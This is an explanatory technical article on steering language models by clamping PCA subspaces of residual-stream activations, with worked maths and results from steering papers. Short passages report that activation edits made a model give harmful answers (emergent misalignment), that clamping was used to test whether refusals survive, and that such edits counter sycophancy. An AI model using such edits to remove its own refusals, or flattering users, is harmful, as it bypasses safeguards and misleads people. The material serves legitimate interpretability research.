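# Activation steering by clamping PCA subspaces of the residual stream in large language models

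## Residual-stream activations and how they are steered

Activation steering is a family of techniques for changing a language model's behavior while it runs. These techniques edit the model's activations, the vectors it computes between the input text and the next word, without changing its weights or the user's prompt. Clamping a PCA subspace is one such technique. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method, first finds a few directions along which a set of activations varies most. While the model generates text, code then sets the activations to a reference value along those directions, or moves them part of the way there, and leaves the rest of each activation unchanged. Researchers have used related edits to counter sycophancy (agreeing with a user regardless of the facts) and a chatbot's drift from its assistant role into another character. No canonical paper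 defines the method, which combines techniques that different groups published separately for different purposes.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model repeatedly predicts the next token in a text, where tokens are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model first converts each token into a vector, called its embedding. In GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, this vector has 1,600 coordinates, and larger models use wider vectors. A stack of layers then updates the vectors. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and the feed-forward network, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the last token's vector into a score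 for every entry in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities of the next token.

Neither part of a layer overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it. Let h be the vector for one token as it enters a layer, and let N stand for a normalisation step, to which the text returns below. In most current designs the layer computes

a = h + Attention(N(h))

h_next = a + MLP(N(a))

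where Attention also takes in the vectors of earlier tokens, which the notation leaves out. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave this running vector the name residual stream. At any depth it is the sum of the token's embedding and everything the layers have added so far. An activation, written h from here on, is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so a text of 100 tokens gives 3,200 activations, counting only the values at the ends of layers.

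Layers change the residual stream only by adding to it, so an edit at layer 10 reaches layers 11, 12 and so on directly, and attention carries its effects to later tokens. Elhage and colleagues point out that information in the stream persists until a later layer actively removes it, and they saw hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons do this. Later layers can also undo an edit by adding back what it removed.

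They also argue in their paper that the stream has no privileged basis, because rotating the whole space and every weight matrix to match would give the same model. A single coordinate of h therefore need not mean anything by itself, so steering researchers look for directions, which are weighted combinations of many coordinates. Trained models do not fully fit this argument, because a few particular coordinates take unusually large values at a few token positions. Delisle and Tan (2026) study these values, called massive activations, in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*.

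### Reading and overwriting an activation with a hook

The usual tool for the edit is a hook, a function that a programmer attaches to a layer. In PyTorch, a library researchers commonly use to run open models, the hook runs each time the layer finishes computing its output, and it receives the layer, the input and the output. If the hook returns a modified output, that version replaces the original; otherwise the output passes on unchanged. Attaching a hook also returns a handle, whose remove function detaches the hook and restores the model to its previous state. These rules come from the documentation of *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, which attaches a hook to all modules at once and which PyTorch recommends only for debugging and profiling. Its counterpart for a single layer is *register_forward_hook*.

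A forward pass is one run of the network from input text to next-token scores. To collect data, a hook copies h during the pass and leaves it unchanged. To steer, the hook computes a new vector from h and returns it in place of h. Generating text takes one forward pass per new token, so the hook runs again for each token.

Researchers can collect activations at some tokens and steer at others. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, recorded activations only at the token just before the closing parenthesis in "Answer: (A)", then edited every position during generation. The point within the layer also varies, though most work edits the stream after the MLP adds its output. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes hooks before and after the MLP in Google's Gemma 2, which separate how much attention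 and the MLP each contribute along a given direction.

### Directions and subspaces

A direction is a vector v of length 1. The dot product h·v multiplies h and v coordinate by coordinate and sums the results. Because v has length 1, this sum is the projection of h on v, which measures how far h extends along that direction and is negative if h points the other way. For example, if h = (3, 4, 12) and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), then h·v = 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. The part of h along v is 5v = (3, 4, 0), and the remainder is (0, 0, 12). An edit along v changes the 5 but leaves the remainder unchanged.

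Two directions are orthogonal if their dot product is zero. A set of k mutually orthogonal directions v₁, …, v_k, each of length 1, is an orthonormal basis, and the vectors one can build by scaling and adding them form a subspace of rank k. Put the k directions side by side as the columns of a matrix V. The projector

P = VVᵀ

keeps the part of a vector that lies inside the subspace and drops the rest. In full, Ph = (h·v₁)v₁ + … + (h·v_k)v_k. Every activation then splits in exactly one way:

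h = Ph + (h − Ph)

The two parts are orthogonal, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of h. In the example, 25 + 144 = 169, and h has length 13. The projector depends on the subspace, not on the basis chosen for it. Flipping the sign of v₁, for instance, leaves the projector unchanged because v₁ appears in it twice, so the signs cancel. This matters in practice because PCA leaves the sign of each component arbitrary.

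Steering behaviour this way depends on behaviours being, at least roughly, directions in activation space. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) states it as the claim that concepts correspond to fixed linear directions in that space. One way to estimate such a direction is the mean difference, which *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) writes as δ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, where μ⁺ is the average activation over responses that show the behaviour and μ⁻ is the average over a comparison group.

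Two kinds of evidence support the hypothesis. A probe, a small classifier trained on activations, can often detect from h whether a concept is present. Pushing h along the probe's direction can also change the output in the expected way. Only the second is evidence about control, and it needs comparison edits because a large enough push in any direction will disturb a model. Under the protocol in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, a direction counts as causally relevant only if its effect clearly exceeds that of 100 random directions of the same length and of 10 directions from irrelevant word pairs. Hsu and colleagues found that, with a steering coefficient that adapts to the context, even a random direction or a single neuron at each layer could steer a model on several of their tasks, though generally less well than a direction from a probe.

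The hypothesis also has limits. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which some concepts had no purely linear representation, and other work in which sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise lay along distinct directions that researchers could steer independently. The main argument for editing a subspace is that if a behaviour consists of several related behaviours, a single direction will miss some of them.

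### What normalisation does to a change of length

Attention and the MLP take N(h) as input, not h itself. The older variant, layer normalisation, subtracts the mean of the coordinates from each coordinate and divides by their standard deviation. The Llama, Qwen and Gemma models skip the subtraction and divide by the root mean square. Both variants then multiply each coordinate by a learned constant, and layer normalisation usually adds another. Elhage and colleagues leave normalisation out of their analysis because, up to a scalar factor, it is a fixed linear map plus a constant that can be absorbed into the neighbouring weights. For steering, that scalar factor is the important part because it depends on h.

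The argument in this paragraph and the next is derived from the formulas, not taken from a published result. Suppose a hook doubles h. Normalisation cancels the doubling, so N(2h) = N(h), apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid division by zero. If earlier tokens are unchanged, attention computes the same update as before, but the layer adds it to a vector twice as long, so the update has half its previous relative weight. Most models normalise once more before the final scores, which removes the overall length there too. Changing only the length of h therefore does not directly strengthen or weaken any behaviour, but it changes how much the stream's existing contents count relative to what later layers add.

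Editing only one part of h has a side effect of the same origin. Let the part inside the subspace have length 12 and the part outside length 5, so that h has length 13. If an edit sets the inside part to zero, the length drops to 5, and the next layer receives the outside part magnified by 13/5, or 2.6 times, although the edit never touched it. Had the inside part been the short one, with length 5 against 12, the magnification would be 13/12, about 8 percent. "Leaves the rest unchanged" is thus true of the stream and only approximately true of what the next layer computes with. (The figures assume the root-mean-square variant.)

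In practice, the largest principal component of raw activations can mostly reflect their length. In the middle of Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, Delisle and Tan found a correlation above 0.999 between an activation's projection on the first principal component and its length. In the smaller Pythia-160M, the first component accounted for 64 percent of the variance after the last layer but only 6 percent after the final normalisation. Someone who runs PCA on raw activations and clamps the top component may therefore be clamping little besides length.

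The effect of a steering vector also depends on its length relative to that of the residual stream. Adding a vector of length 10 is a large change to a stream of length 20 but a negligible one to a stream of length 500. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) therefore scaled their steering vectors to the average length of the residual stream at the relevant layer.

### Additive steering

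The historical starting point is addition. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, take two short prompts that differ in the property of interest, for instance "Love" and "Hate". They pad the prompts to equal length, run the model on each and record the activations h₊ and h₋ at the input of a chosen layer. The difference between the two is the steering vector. When the model then processes a user's text, they add the vector to the stream at that layer and let the forward pass continue:

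h′ = h + c(h₊ − h₋)

The number c sets the steering strength. Adding the love-minus-hate vector changed a continuation of "I hate you because" from an insult to a declaration of love. In GPT-2 XL, adding a wedding vector at the best layer raised the share of completions that mention weddings from about 2 percent to over 90 percent. Steering changed toxicity less. On prompts that tend to draw toxic text, the average toxicity score of OPT, an open model from Meta, fell from 0.134 to 0.112, while a measure of disfluent writing rose from 8.9 to 13.8.

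In 2022, Subramani and colleagues obtained steering vectors by gradient descent. Turner and colleagues, who acknowledge this earlier work, replaced the search in 2023 with two forward passes and a subtraction. Unlike most of its successors, their method added the vector at only some token positions.

According to Hsu and colleagues, steering now commonly adds a fixed multiple of one direction to the residual stream at every token, and often at every layer. Researchers get the direction from a difference in mean activations or from a trained probe. They choose the multiple by trying several values and having human or model judges score the resulting text.

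### Why clamp instead of add

An added vector moves every token by the same amount, wherever the token already is. A clamp moves each token according to its current position. The difference shows in an invented example with one direction, three tokens, an added push of 4 and a clamp to a baseline of 2:

| Projection before the edit | After adding 4 | After clamping to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 2 |
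| 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 9 | 13 | 2 |

Addition pushes the middle token off the baseline, where it already was, and pushes the last token, which was already too high, even higher. Hsu and colleagues regard this as the more fundamental weakness of a fixed strength, since some inputs get too much steering and others too little, and no single value of c corrects both. They instead use a small set of example texts to learn a rule that computes the coefficient from the activation itself. A clamp along one direction is a special case of their formula, with the coefficient equal to the baseline's projection minus the token's, though this is again a derivation and not a claim of theirs. The clamp needs no training, but someone has to choose the baseline.

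In the table, clamping erases the differences between the tokens, while addition preserves them. If those differences carried useful information, such as which of two speakers a sentence belongs to, later layers can no longer get it from that direction. Capping is a compromise that clamps only the tokens whose projection has passed a threshold. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) describes a version that raises projections below a floor and leaves ordinary variation above it unchanged.

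The full method draws on three lines of work. Lu and colleagues cap activations when they leave their normal range along a single direction, which separates a model's default assistant character from other roles. Chen and colleagues find a PCA subspace from pairs of sycophantic and honest answers and scale the part of each activation inside it by a different factor from the rest. Interpretability researchers replace the part of an activation along a direction with its average over a dataset. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) did this in its causal experiments. Delisle and Tan did it with the first principal component, but they measured the loss in next-token prediction rather than any change in behaviour. None of these studies holds a PCA subspace of several dimensions at a chosen baseline to change what a model does, so each tests only part of the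 method.

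## Finding the subspace with PCA

A clamp needs a projector P, and PCA computes one from recorded activations. The computation is short and standard, but whether the resulting subspace is related to a behaviour depends mostly on which activations the researcher uses.

### From recorded activations to a projector

The procedure runs separately at each layer:

1. Run the model on n texts and record one vector for each, x₁ to x_n, with d coordinates.
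2. Compute the mean μ of these vectors and subtract it from each one. Statisticians call this centring.
3. Stack the centred vectors as the rows of a matrix X with n rows and d columns.
4. Factor X by singular value decomposition, X = LΣRᵀ. The columns of R are mutually orthogonal directions of length 1, and Σ holds one singular value σ for each direction, largest first.
5. Keep the first k columns of R as the matrix V.
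6. Form the projector P = VVᵀ.

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HeadEdit*, follow these steps with differences between paired responses as the vectors.

The columns of R are the principal components. The first, v₁, is the direction of length 1 that maximises the sum of the squared projections (x_i − μ)·v. Each later component does the same among the directions orthogonal to the earlier ones. The squared projections on v_j add up to σ_j², so the first k components account for this share of the total variance:

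(σ₁² + … + σ_k²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

The explained variance is the share of the total variance that the chosen components capture. It equals the sum of their squared singular values divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. If the singular values are 6, 3 and 2, their squares are 36, 9 and 4, so the first component explains 36/49, or 73 percent, of the variance, and the first two together explain 45/49, or 92 percent.

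Explained variance measures how much of the spread among the vectors in the matrix the components capture, but a direction with a large spread may have little effect on behaviour. Explained variance is also misleading for small samples. After centring, n vectors span at most n − 1 dimensions, so four components explain 100 percent of the variance of any five vectors, even random ones. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) found in *Representation Engineering* that 5 to 128 examples were typically enough, but they kept only the first component. A subspace of rank 10 or 20 needs more data and a check of its explained variance on held-out texts.

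### Which tokens to record

A response has one activation vector per token at a given layer. The researcher can use the vector from a single token, average the vectors across all tokens, or enter each one as a separate row in the PCA data matrix.

By default, Zou and colleagues record activations at the last token of a template that ends, for example, with "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is", where the model's next word would be the judgement. Their tests show how much the position can matter. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat, they used the first principal component to measure how happy a described scenario was. When the prompt included a misleading opinion from the user, accuracy fell from 79.2 to 67.8 percent at the last token, but only from 76.5 to 74.6 percent at the token "happiness", a few places earlier.

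When two responses share a prompt, their activations at the end of the prompt are identical, so the difference there is zero. He and colleagues therefore record activations after the responses have begun to diverge, but they edit the model earlier, when it starts to respond. This works only if the subspace already carries information about the coming behaviour at that earlier point. In all three tasks they studied on Qwen3-4B, a probe on the activation's coordinates within the subspace predicted that behaviour better than a probe on random subspaces of equal rank.

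Lu and colleagues average activations over all tokens in a response. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) averages over the tokens in each prompt and then over prompts, so that long prompts don't count for more. Averaging removes most of the variation between tokens, such as the difference between a comma and a noun. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for making a model answer in a chosen language, includes a PCA method that keeps this variation by using 500,000 separate tokens per language.

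Averaging can also weaken the useful part of the signal. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compares steering vectors taken from different token positions. PCA on differences between positive and negative examples gave the strongest steering in its main comparison. Vectors averaged over the prompt and answer lost 8 to 22 percentage points of steering success, depending on the model, when the direction that PCA had found at what the paper calls boundary activations was removed from them. Vectors averaged over the answer alone lost less, but they had steered poorly to begin with.

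### Raw activations and class averages

If the rows are raw activations from a mixed pool of texts, PCA finds whatever varies most in the pool. Suppose half the texts show a behaviour and half do not, and let δ be the mean difference between the halves. Along any direction v of length 1, the variance of the pool is

(average variance within the two halves along v) + (δ·v)²/4

A mean difference of length 4 therefore contributes a variance of 4 along its own direction. If a topic or writing style has a variance of 9 within each half, the first component will mostly reflect that topic or style instead. In a raw residual stream, a few very large activations can contribute even more variance.

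Averaging the activations of each class before running PCA shrinks the first term of the formula, because differences between individual texts largely cancel. Lu and colleagues used this method to build what they call persona space for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, including *gamer*, *oracle* and *hive*. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote five system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) for each role, and 240 questions that different characters would answer differently. Pairing every prompt with every question gave 1,200 responses per role.

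GPT-4.1 mini then labeled each response as full, partial or no role-play. For each role, the researchers averaged the middle-layer activations over all response tokens to get one vector for full role-play and one for partial, provided at least ten responses had that label. This produced 377 to 463 role vectors, depending on the model. The researchers then subtracted the mean of these vectors and ran PCA.

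Between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, explained 70 percent of the variance among role vectors. The components of persona space explained only 19.4 to 33.6 percent of the variance among activations from 18,777 responses in a dataset of real chats. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the responses. In a space of several thousand dimensions, a random subspace of rank 19 would explain less than 1 percent on average, so clamping the whole persona space would overwrite far more of an ordinary response than clamping a random subspace of equal rank as a control.

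The first component has fantastical characters such as *bard*, *ghost* and *leviathan* at one end and *evaluator*, *reviewer* and *consultant* at the other. To compare models, Lu and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each role vector and the component. This is the dot product after rescaling both vectors to length 1, so 1 means the same direction and 0 means orthogonal. These similarities correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. For the second component, the correlation was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 between Gemma and either of them. For the third, it was 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, and Gemma's component was nearly unrelated to theirs. In a subspace built from these three components, only the first dimension would mean roughly the same thing across models.

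The models' default character, called the Assistant, lies almost at the end of the first component. On a scale where the two most extreme roles mark 0 and 1, it was 0.03 from the nearer end. On the other nine of the top ten components, it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end.

Even so, Lu and colleagues used a mean difference instead of the first component for their main experiments. They subtracted the average of all vectors for full role-play from the average default activation and called the result the Assistant Axis. Its cosine similarity with the first component is above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model and above 0.60 at every layer. At a similarity of 0.71, about half of the axis's squared length lies along the first component. The two directions worked equally well in their interventions, but they recommend the mean difference for repeating the work on other models,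 because the first component there may not separate the Assistant from other characters.

### Paired differences and the centring problem

Pairing activations removes unwanted variation before averaging. Each row of the PCA input is the difference between the activations for two responses to the same prompt, or for the same response under two opposite instructions. Whatever the two have in common, such as the topic, cancels out. Chen and colleagues used pairs of this kind to find their sycophancy subspace.

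With differences, however, centring can remove the very thing the pairs were meant to isolate. For class averages, the mean is the position that all classes share, and nobody needs it. For paired differences, the mean is the mean difference itself. An invented example with four pairs in two dimensions shows the effect:

| | As recorded | Centred | Every second sign flipped, then centred |
|---|---|---|---|
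| Pair 1 | (4, 1) | (0, 1) | (4, −0.5) |
| Pair 2 | (4, −1) | (0, −1) | (−4, −0.5) |
| Pair 3 | (4, 2) | (0, 2) | (4, 0.5) |
| Pair 4 | (4, −2) | (0, −2) | (−4, 0.5) |
| First component | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Share of squared length | 64/74 = 86% | 10/10 = 100% | 64/65 = 98% |

In every pair, the behaviour shifts the activation by 4 along the first axis. Centring subtracts the mean difference, (4, 0), and leaves only the variation between pairs. The first component is therefore (0, 1), at right angles to the mean difference. A rank-1 clamp on this component would erase the variation between pairs but leave the shift of 4 unchanged. The explained variance would not reveal this problem, because it would be 100 percent.

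Real differences are less uniform. If the pairs were (1, 1), (7, 1), (1, −1) and (7, −1), the mean would again be (4, 0), but the first component after centring would be (1, 0), because the differences now vary more along the first axis than along the second. Centring hides the mean shift only to the extent that the shift is the same in every pair.

He and colleagues measured how much of it survives in practice. They used When2Tool, a benchmark of questions that a model should answer either directly or by calling an external tool. With μ for the mean of the paired differences, they computed |Pμ|²/|μ|², the fraction of its squared length inside the centred PCA subspace:

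| Model | Rank 4 | Rank 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 67.0% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 51.1% | 62.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 37.4% | 43.0% |

Centred PCA recovers much of the mean difference, whereas a random subspace of rank 8 would capture well under 1 percent of it. On Llama, however, centred PCA still misses more than half.

Their remedy is to reserve one of the k directions for μ/|μ| and fill the other k − 1 with principal components of the centred differences after removing their part along μ. They compared the two subspaces on Llama by clamping the part of the activation inside the subspace to zero after the final normalisation, just before the model computes its vocabulary scores. At rank 8, reserving a direction for μ raised the share of correct decisions about tool use from 65.6 to 66.8 percent and the share of necessary tool calls made from 94.0 to 97.5 percent. At rank 4,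 the gains were 1.5 and 2.9 points. The gains in accuracy are small, and an accuracy near 65 percent has a standard error of about one point even on the benchmark's full test set of 2,250 questions. He and colleagues used this variant only for Llama on this task and do not claim that other models need it.

One reason to centre the differences before PCA is that their mean contains everything that consistently separates the two sets of responses, including format, tone and stock phrases. If every undesirable response in a dataset is also longer, the mean includes length. Centring removes these constant side effects, but it also removes the constant part of the behaviour. No formula can tell the two apart, so whether to centre depends on how carefully the pairs were matched.

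*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) groups source and target activations into clusters and computes a steering vector from each source cluster to each target cluster. It then writes each steering vector as the overall mean vector plus a combination of principal components of the centred vectors, so PCA describes only how the shift varies across clusters.

### The recipe in *Representation Engineering*

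Zou and colleagues made PCA a common way to find steering directions, and their recipe retains the mean difference. It has two versions. For what they call functions, such as honesty, they give the model an instruction to be honest and an opposite one, record the activations A⁺ and A⁻ at each token of the response, and run PCA on

(−1)^i (A⁺ − A⁻)

where i numbers the pairs. The factor (−1)^i reverses every second difference, as in the last column of the worked example. Reversing a row leaves its contribution to the squared lengths unchanged but moves the average of the rows along the mean difference towards zero, so centring has little left to remove. This explanation follows from the algebra; the paper gives the formula without a reason.

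For concepts, such as truthfulness or the happiness of a scenario, Zou and colleagues pair the example texts at random and by default use no labels. The difference between two randomly drawn texts has twice the covariance of the pool they came from. Apart from a normalisation step, this version must therefore find the same components as PCA on the raw pool, and topic and style can affect it just as much. (This is also a derivation.) Zou and colleagues observe that it works best when the two texts in a pair are similar in everything except the concept.

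The remaining steps, given in an appendix to the paper, are to normalise each difference, run PCA, keep the first component as the "reading vector", and use labels to choose its sign. The appendix does not define the normalisation. The sign matters when adding the vector but not when clamping.

The direction worked well for reading a model. Three LLaMA-2-Chat models averaged 32.3 percent under standard scoring on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When the researchers instead chose the answer by its projection on the truthfulness direction, the averages were between 56.8 and 60.7 percent, depending on which small set of examples was used to find the direction. These results don't show what editing activations along the direction would do.

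Later papers describe versions of the recipe that are not equivalent. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2025) describes subtracting the mean from the difference vectors and then applying PCA. He et al. include a "RePE" baseline that takes the first component of centred paired differences. Both procedures can run into the problem in the worked example unless the signs of the differences vary.

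*EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, offers two options. "Center PCA" subtracts each pair's midpoint from both of its activations, leaving plus and minus half the pair's difference. These rows average to zero, so centring them does not remove the mean difference. "Diff PCA" runs PCA on the differences directly. Standard PCA routines centre their input by default, which removes the mean difference unless centring is turned off.

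### Differences between a fine-tuned and a base model

A pair can also come from running two models on the same text. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on examples of insecure code, then ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 6,000 prompts and subtracted the activations token by token. Because the text is identical, this method needs no contrasting responses, and differences in wording cannot affect the matrix. PCA on these differences finds directions along which the effect of fine-tuning varies from prompt to prompt. Centring removes the mean difference, which is the part of the effect common to all prompts, so the earlier warning about centring applies here too.

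The experiment concerned emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. Adding three times the mean difference to the original model at four middle layers made it give coherent harmful answers to 23.3 percent of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT. The fine-tuned model did so for 19.8 percent, and the unedited original for none. Vectors from a model trained on secure code caused no comparable increase, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the effect.

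Cao and colleagues also projected the steering vector onto subspaces of increasing rank. The share of harmful answers rose quickly up to about rank 4 and levelled off at rank 10. These results suggest that a few dimensions account for most of the effect of the narrow training. But because all of these edits were additive, they do not show that clamping those dimensions would remove the effect from the fine-tuned model.

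### How PCA directions compare with mean differences

The mean difference far outperformed PCA in *CLaS-Bench*, which tests steering a model to answer in a target language, with 70 questions in each of 32 languages. The score is the harmonic mean of how often the answers are in the target language and how relevant they are. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adding the mean difference averaged 84.5 out of 100, while adding a PCA-based vector averaged 15.1, the lowest of the eight methods compared. Simply asking the model in English to answer in the target language scored 67.7. The mean difference scored higher than PCA in all 32 languages.

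The PCA method in this test is an unusual one, though. It takes 20 principal components of the target language's own centred activations, projects the current activation h onto them, rescales the result to length 1 and adds a multiple of it:

h′ = h + α · Ph/|Ph|

The matrix contains only activations from the target language, and centring removes their mean, which is what separates that language from the rest. The components therefore describe how German text, for example, varies internally. The edit then pushes each activation further along its own projection onto the subspace, so a French prompt gets no consistent push towards German. A model that always replied relevantly in the language of the question would answer in the target language 1 time in 32 and score about 6, not far below 15.1. These observations come from the formulas, not from the benchmark paper. The result is evidence against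 this edit more than against using PCA to find a subspace.

He and colleagues compared the two methods more closely by taking the mean difference and the first centred component from the same pairs and adding each at the same candidate layers and strengths. Across three models and three tasks, the mean difference gave higher accuracy in five cases and the principal component in three, with one tie. The largest gap in accuracy, 69.7 against 63.4 percent, was on Qwen3-4B in a test of whether models answer harmless requests and refuse unsafe ones. The gap was nearly as large on Llama in the tool-use task, at 70.0 against 64.3 percent. There the mean difference cut unnecessary tool use from 100 to 69.3 percent, and the principal component only to 97.9 percent. Centred PCA had also captured the smallest part of the mean difference in that task and model. The two findings are consistent, although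 He and colleagues measured the overlap just before the vocabulary scores and steered with these two vectors in middle layers.

### Contrastive covariance

Plain PCA has no way to tell variation that belongs to a behaviour from variation that every text shows. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, change what the computation maximises. They collect activations for several classes, for instance six emotions, and centre all of them on the average of the class means. For each class c they compute a matrix called the scatter,

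S_c = Σ_c + δ_cδ_cᵀ

where Σ_c is the covariance within the class and δ_c is the distance and direction of the class mean from the common centre. The δ_c term keeps the mean shift in the computation, which PCA on the class's own centred activations would discard. For a target class t they then form

A_t = S_t − r · (average of S_c over the other classes)

and keep the k eigenvectors of A_t with the largest eigenvalues, that is, the orthogonal directions along which the target's scatter most exceeds r times the others' average. The weight r sets how heavily variation in the other classes counts against a direction. With r = 0 the computation reduces to PCA about the common centre.

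As a hypothetical example, suppose the target class's mean lies 3 from the centre along a concept axis, with a variance of 1, so its scatter about the centre is 9 + 1 = 10. The other classes' scatter on that axis averages 2. Along a topic axis, every class has a scatter of 20, all of it variance within the class. PCA on the target's own centred activations returns the topic axis, because the variance there is 20 rather than 1. With r = 1, the contrastive method subtracts the other classes' average scatter from the target's and returns the concept axis, where the difference is 10 − 2 = 8, compared with 20 − 20 = 0 on the topic axis.

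Xenos and colleagues tested this by deliberately adding a confound. For ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, they built training sets in which about 90 percent of the examples came from a single group of topics. A steering vector made from δ alone then had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction, and its score fell from 0.565 to 0.306 out of 2. Projecting the vector onto the contrastive subspace reduced the similarity to 0.07 and raised the score to 0.543, without using topic labels. Removing the known topic direction by hand gave a score of 0.583.

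Their main comparison covers three models and four benchmarks. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | TruthfulQA (0–100) | AxBench (0–2) | Personality (0–100) | Emotion (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Prompt instruction | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Mean difference | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Plain PCA | 85.7 | 0.53 | 72.7 | 77.5 |
| Contrastive, k = 32 and r = 1 | 89.3 | 0.70 | 76.5 | 88.7 |
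| Contrastive, tuned | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

Plain PCA, which uses components of the target class's own centred activations, performed about as well as the mean difference. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, it did better on both personality and emotion. The tuned contrastive method beat every other steering method in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark. Part of that lead comes from choosing k and r separately for each concept. With fixed values, the method fell slightly behind the mean difference on personality with Gemma. A prompt instruction still worked best on AxBench.

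All these scores come from additive steering. Xenos and colleagues use the contrastive projector only to filter δ, then add the filtered vector at one layer. The same projector could be used unchanged in a clamp, but they did not try that.

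## How the clamp is computed and applied

A clamp needs the projector P from PCA, a baseline b and a strength α. It replaces an activation h with

h′ = h − αP(h − b)

Here h − b is the gap between the activation and the baseline, P keeps the part of that gap inside the subspace, and α is the fraction of that part that the edit removes. With α = 0 nothing changes. Values between 0 and 1 give a partial clamp, which moves the activation part of the way to the baseline, and α = 1 gives a full clamp. Above 1 the edit overshoots. At α = 2 the activation ends up on the opposite side of the baseline, as far away as it started, and beyond 2 it ends up farther away. A negative α pushes the activation farther from the baseline on its original side.

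### A worked example

Suppose activations have three coordinates and the first two axes span the subspace, so P keeps the first two coordinates and sets the third to zero. The baseline has coordinates (1, 0) in the subspace, and its third coordinate can be anything because P drops it. For h = (5, −2, 7), the gap inside the subspace is (4, −2, 0).

| α | Edited activation | Distance from the baseline inside the subspace |
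|---|---|---|
| 0 | (5, −2, 7) | 4.47 |
| 0.5 | (3, −1, 7) | 2.24 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 7) | 0 |
| 1.5 | (−1, 1, 7) | 2.24 |

A second token, with activation (1, 0, 3), is already at the baseline, so the clamp does not change it at any α. Additive steering with the fixed vector (−4, 2, 0) would move the token at (5, −2, 7) to (1, 0, 7), as the full clamp does, but it would also move the token at (1, 0, 3) to (−3, 2, 3). That is 4.47 from the baseline, as far as the first token was before the edit.

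### What the formula guarantees

Applying P to the edited activation, and using the fact that projecting twice equals projecting once, splits the result into two parts:

inside the subspace: Ph′ = (1 − α)Ph + αPb

outside the subspace: h′ − Ph′ = h − Ph

The clamp leaves the part of the activation outside the subspace unchanged at any strength α. Each application multiplies the gap between the part inside the subspace and its target by 1 − α, so two clamps at α = 0.5 leave a quarter of the gap, the same as one clamp at α = 0.75. A full clamp (α = 1) closes the gap, so repeating it has no effect.

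Flipping the signs of the components or rotating them within the subspace doesn't change the projector. Any other orthonormal basis of the subspace has the form VQ, where Q is a k × k matrix with QQᵀ equal to the identity, so its projector is VQQᵀVᵀ = VVᵀ. In the example, suppose we replace the first two axes with (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6, 0). The gap (4, −2, 0) then has coordinates 0.8 and −4.4, and 0.8(0.6, 0.8, 0) − 4.4(−0.8, 0.6, 0) = (4, −2, 0) again. Chen and colleagues point out that the signs of the components don't affect their rescaling edit for the same reason.

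Rotating the components within the subspace leaves the result unchanged only if every component is clamped with the same strength. A researcher who clamps the first component fully and the second by half therefore has to specify the components themselves, not just the subspace they span.

Conceptors, an older kind of filter, use a different factor for each direction. In *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) write the edit as h′ = c + C(h − c), where c is a reference point and C multiplies the part along each principal direction by r/(r + λ), with r the variance along that direction and λ a constant. With λ = 1, a direction with variance 9 keeps 90 percent of its deviation from c and a direction with variance 1 keeps half. A conceptor therefore retains the high-variance part, which a PCA clamp overwrites. In the version with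 k directions, the part outside them is set to its value at c, whereas a clamp leaves that part unchanged.

### Published edits of this form

Several published edits are special cases of the formula, though few of the papers call them clamps. When b = 0, the formula reduces to h′ = h − αPh. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, used this edit with α = 0.5, 1 and 1.5 on two-layer transformers trained on strings of nested brackets. They found their subspaces with probes instead of PCA. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) uses the full clamp to zero, h′ = (I − P)h, where I is the identity matrix. It builds P from the top k principal directions of a matrix of activation shifts, then applies the edit across a band of layers to test whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

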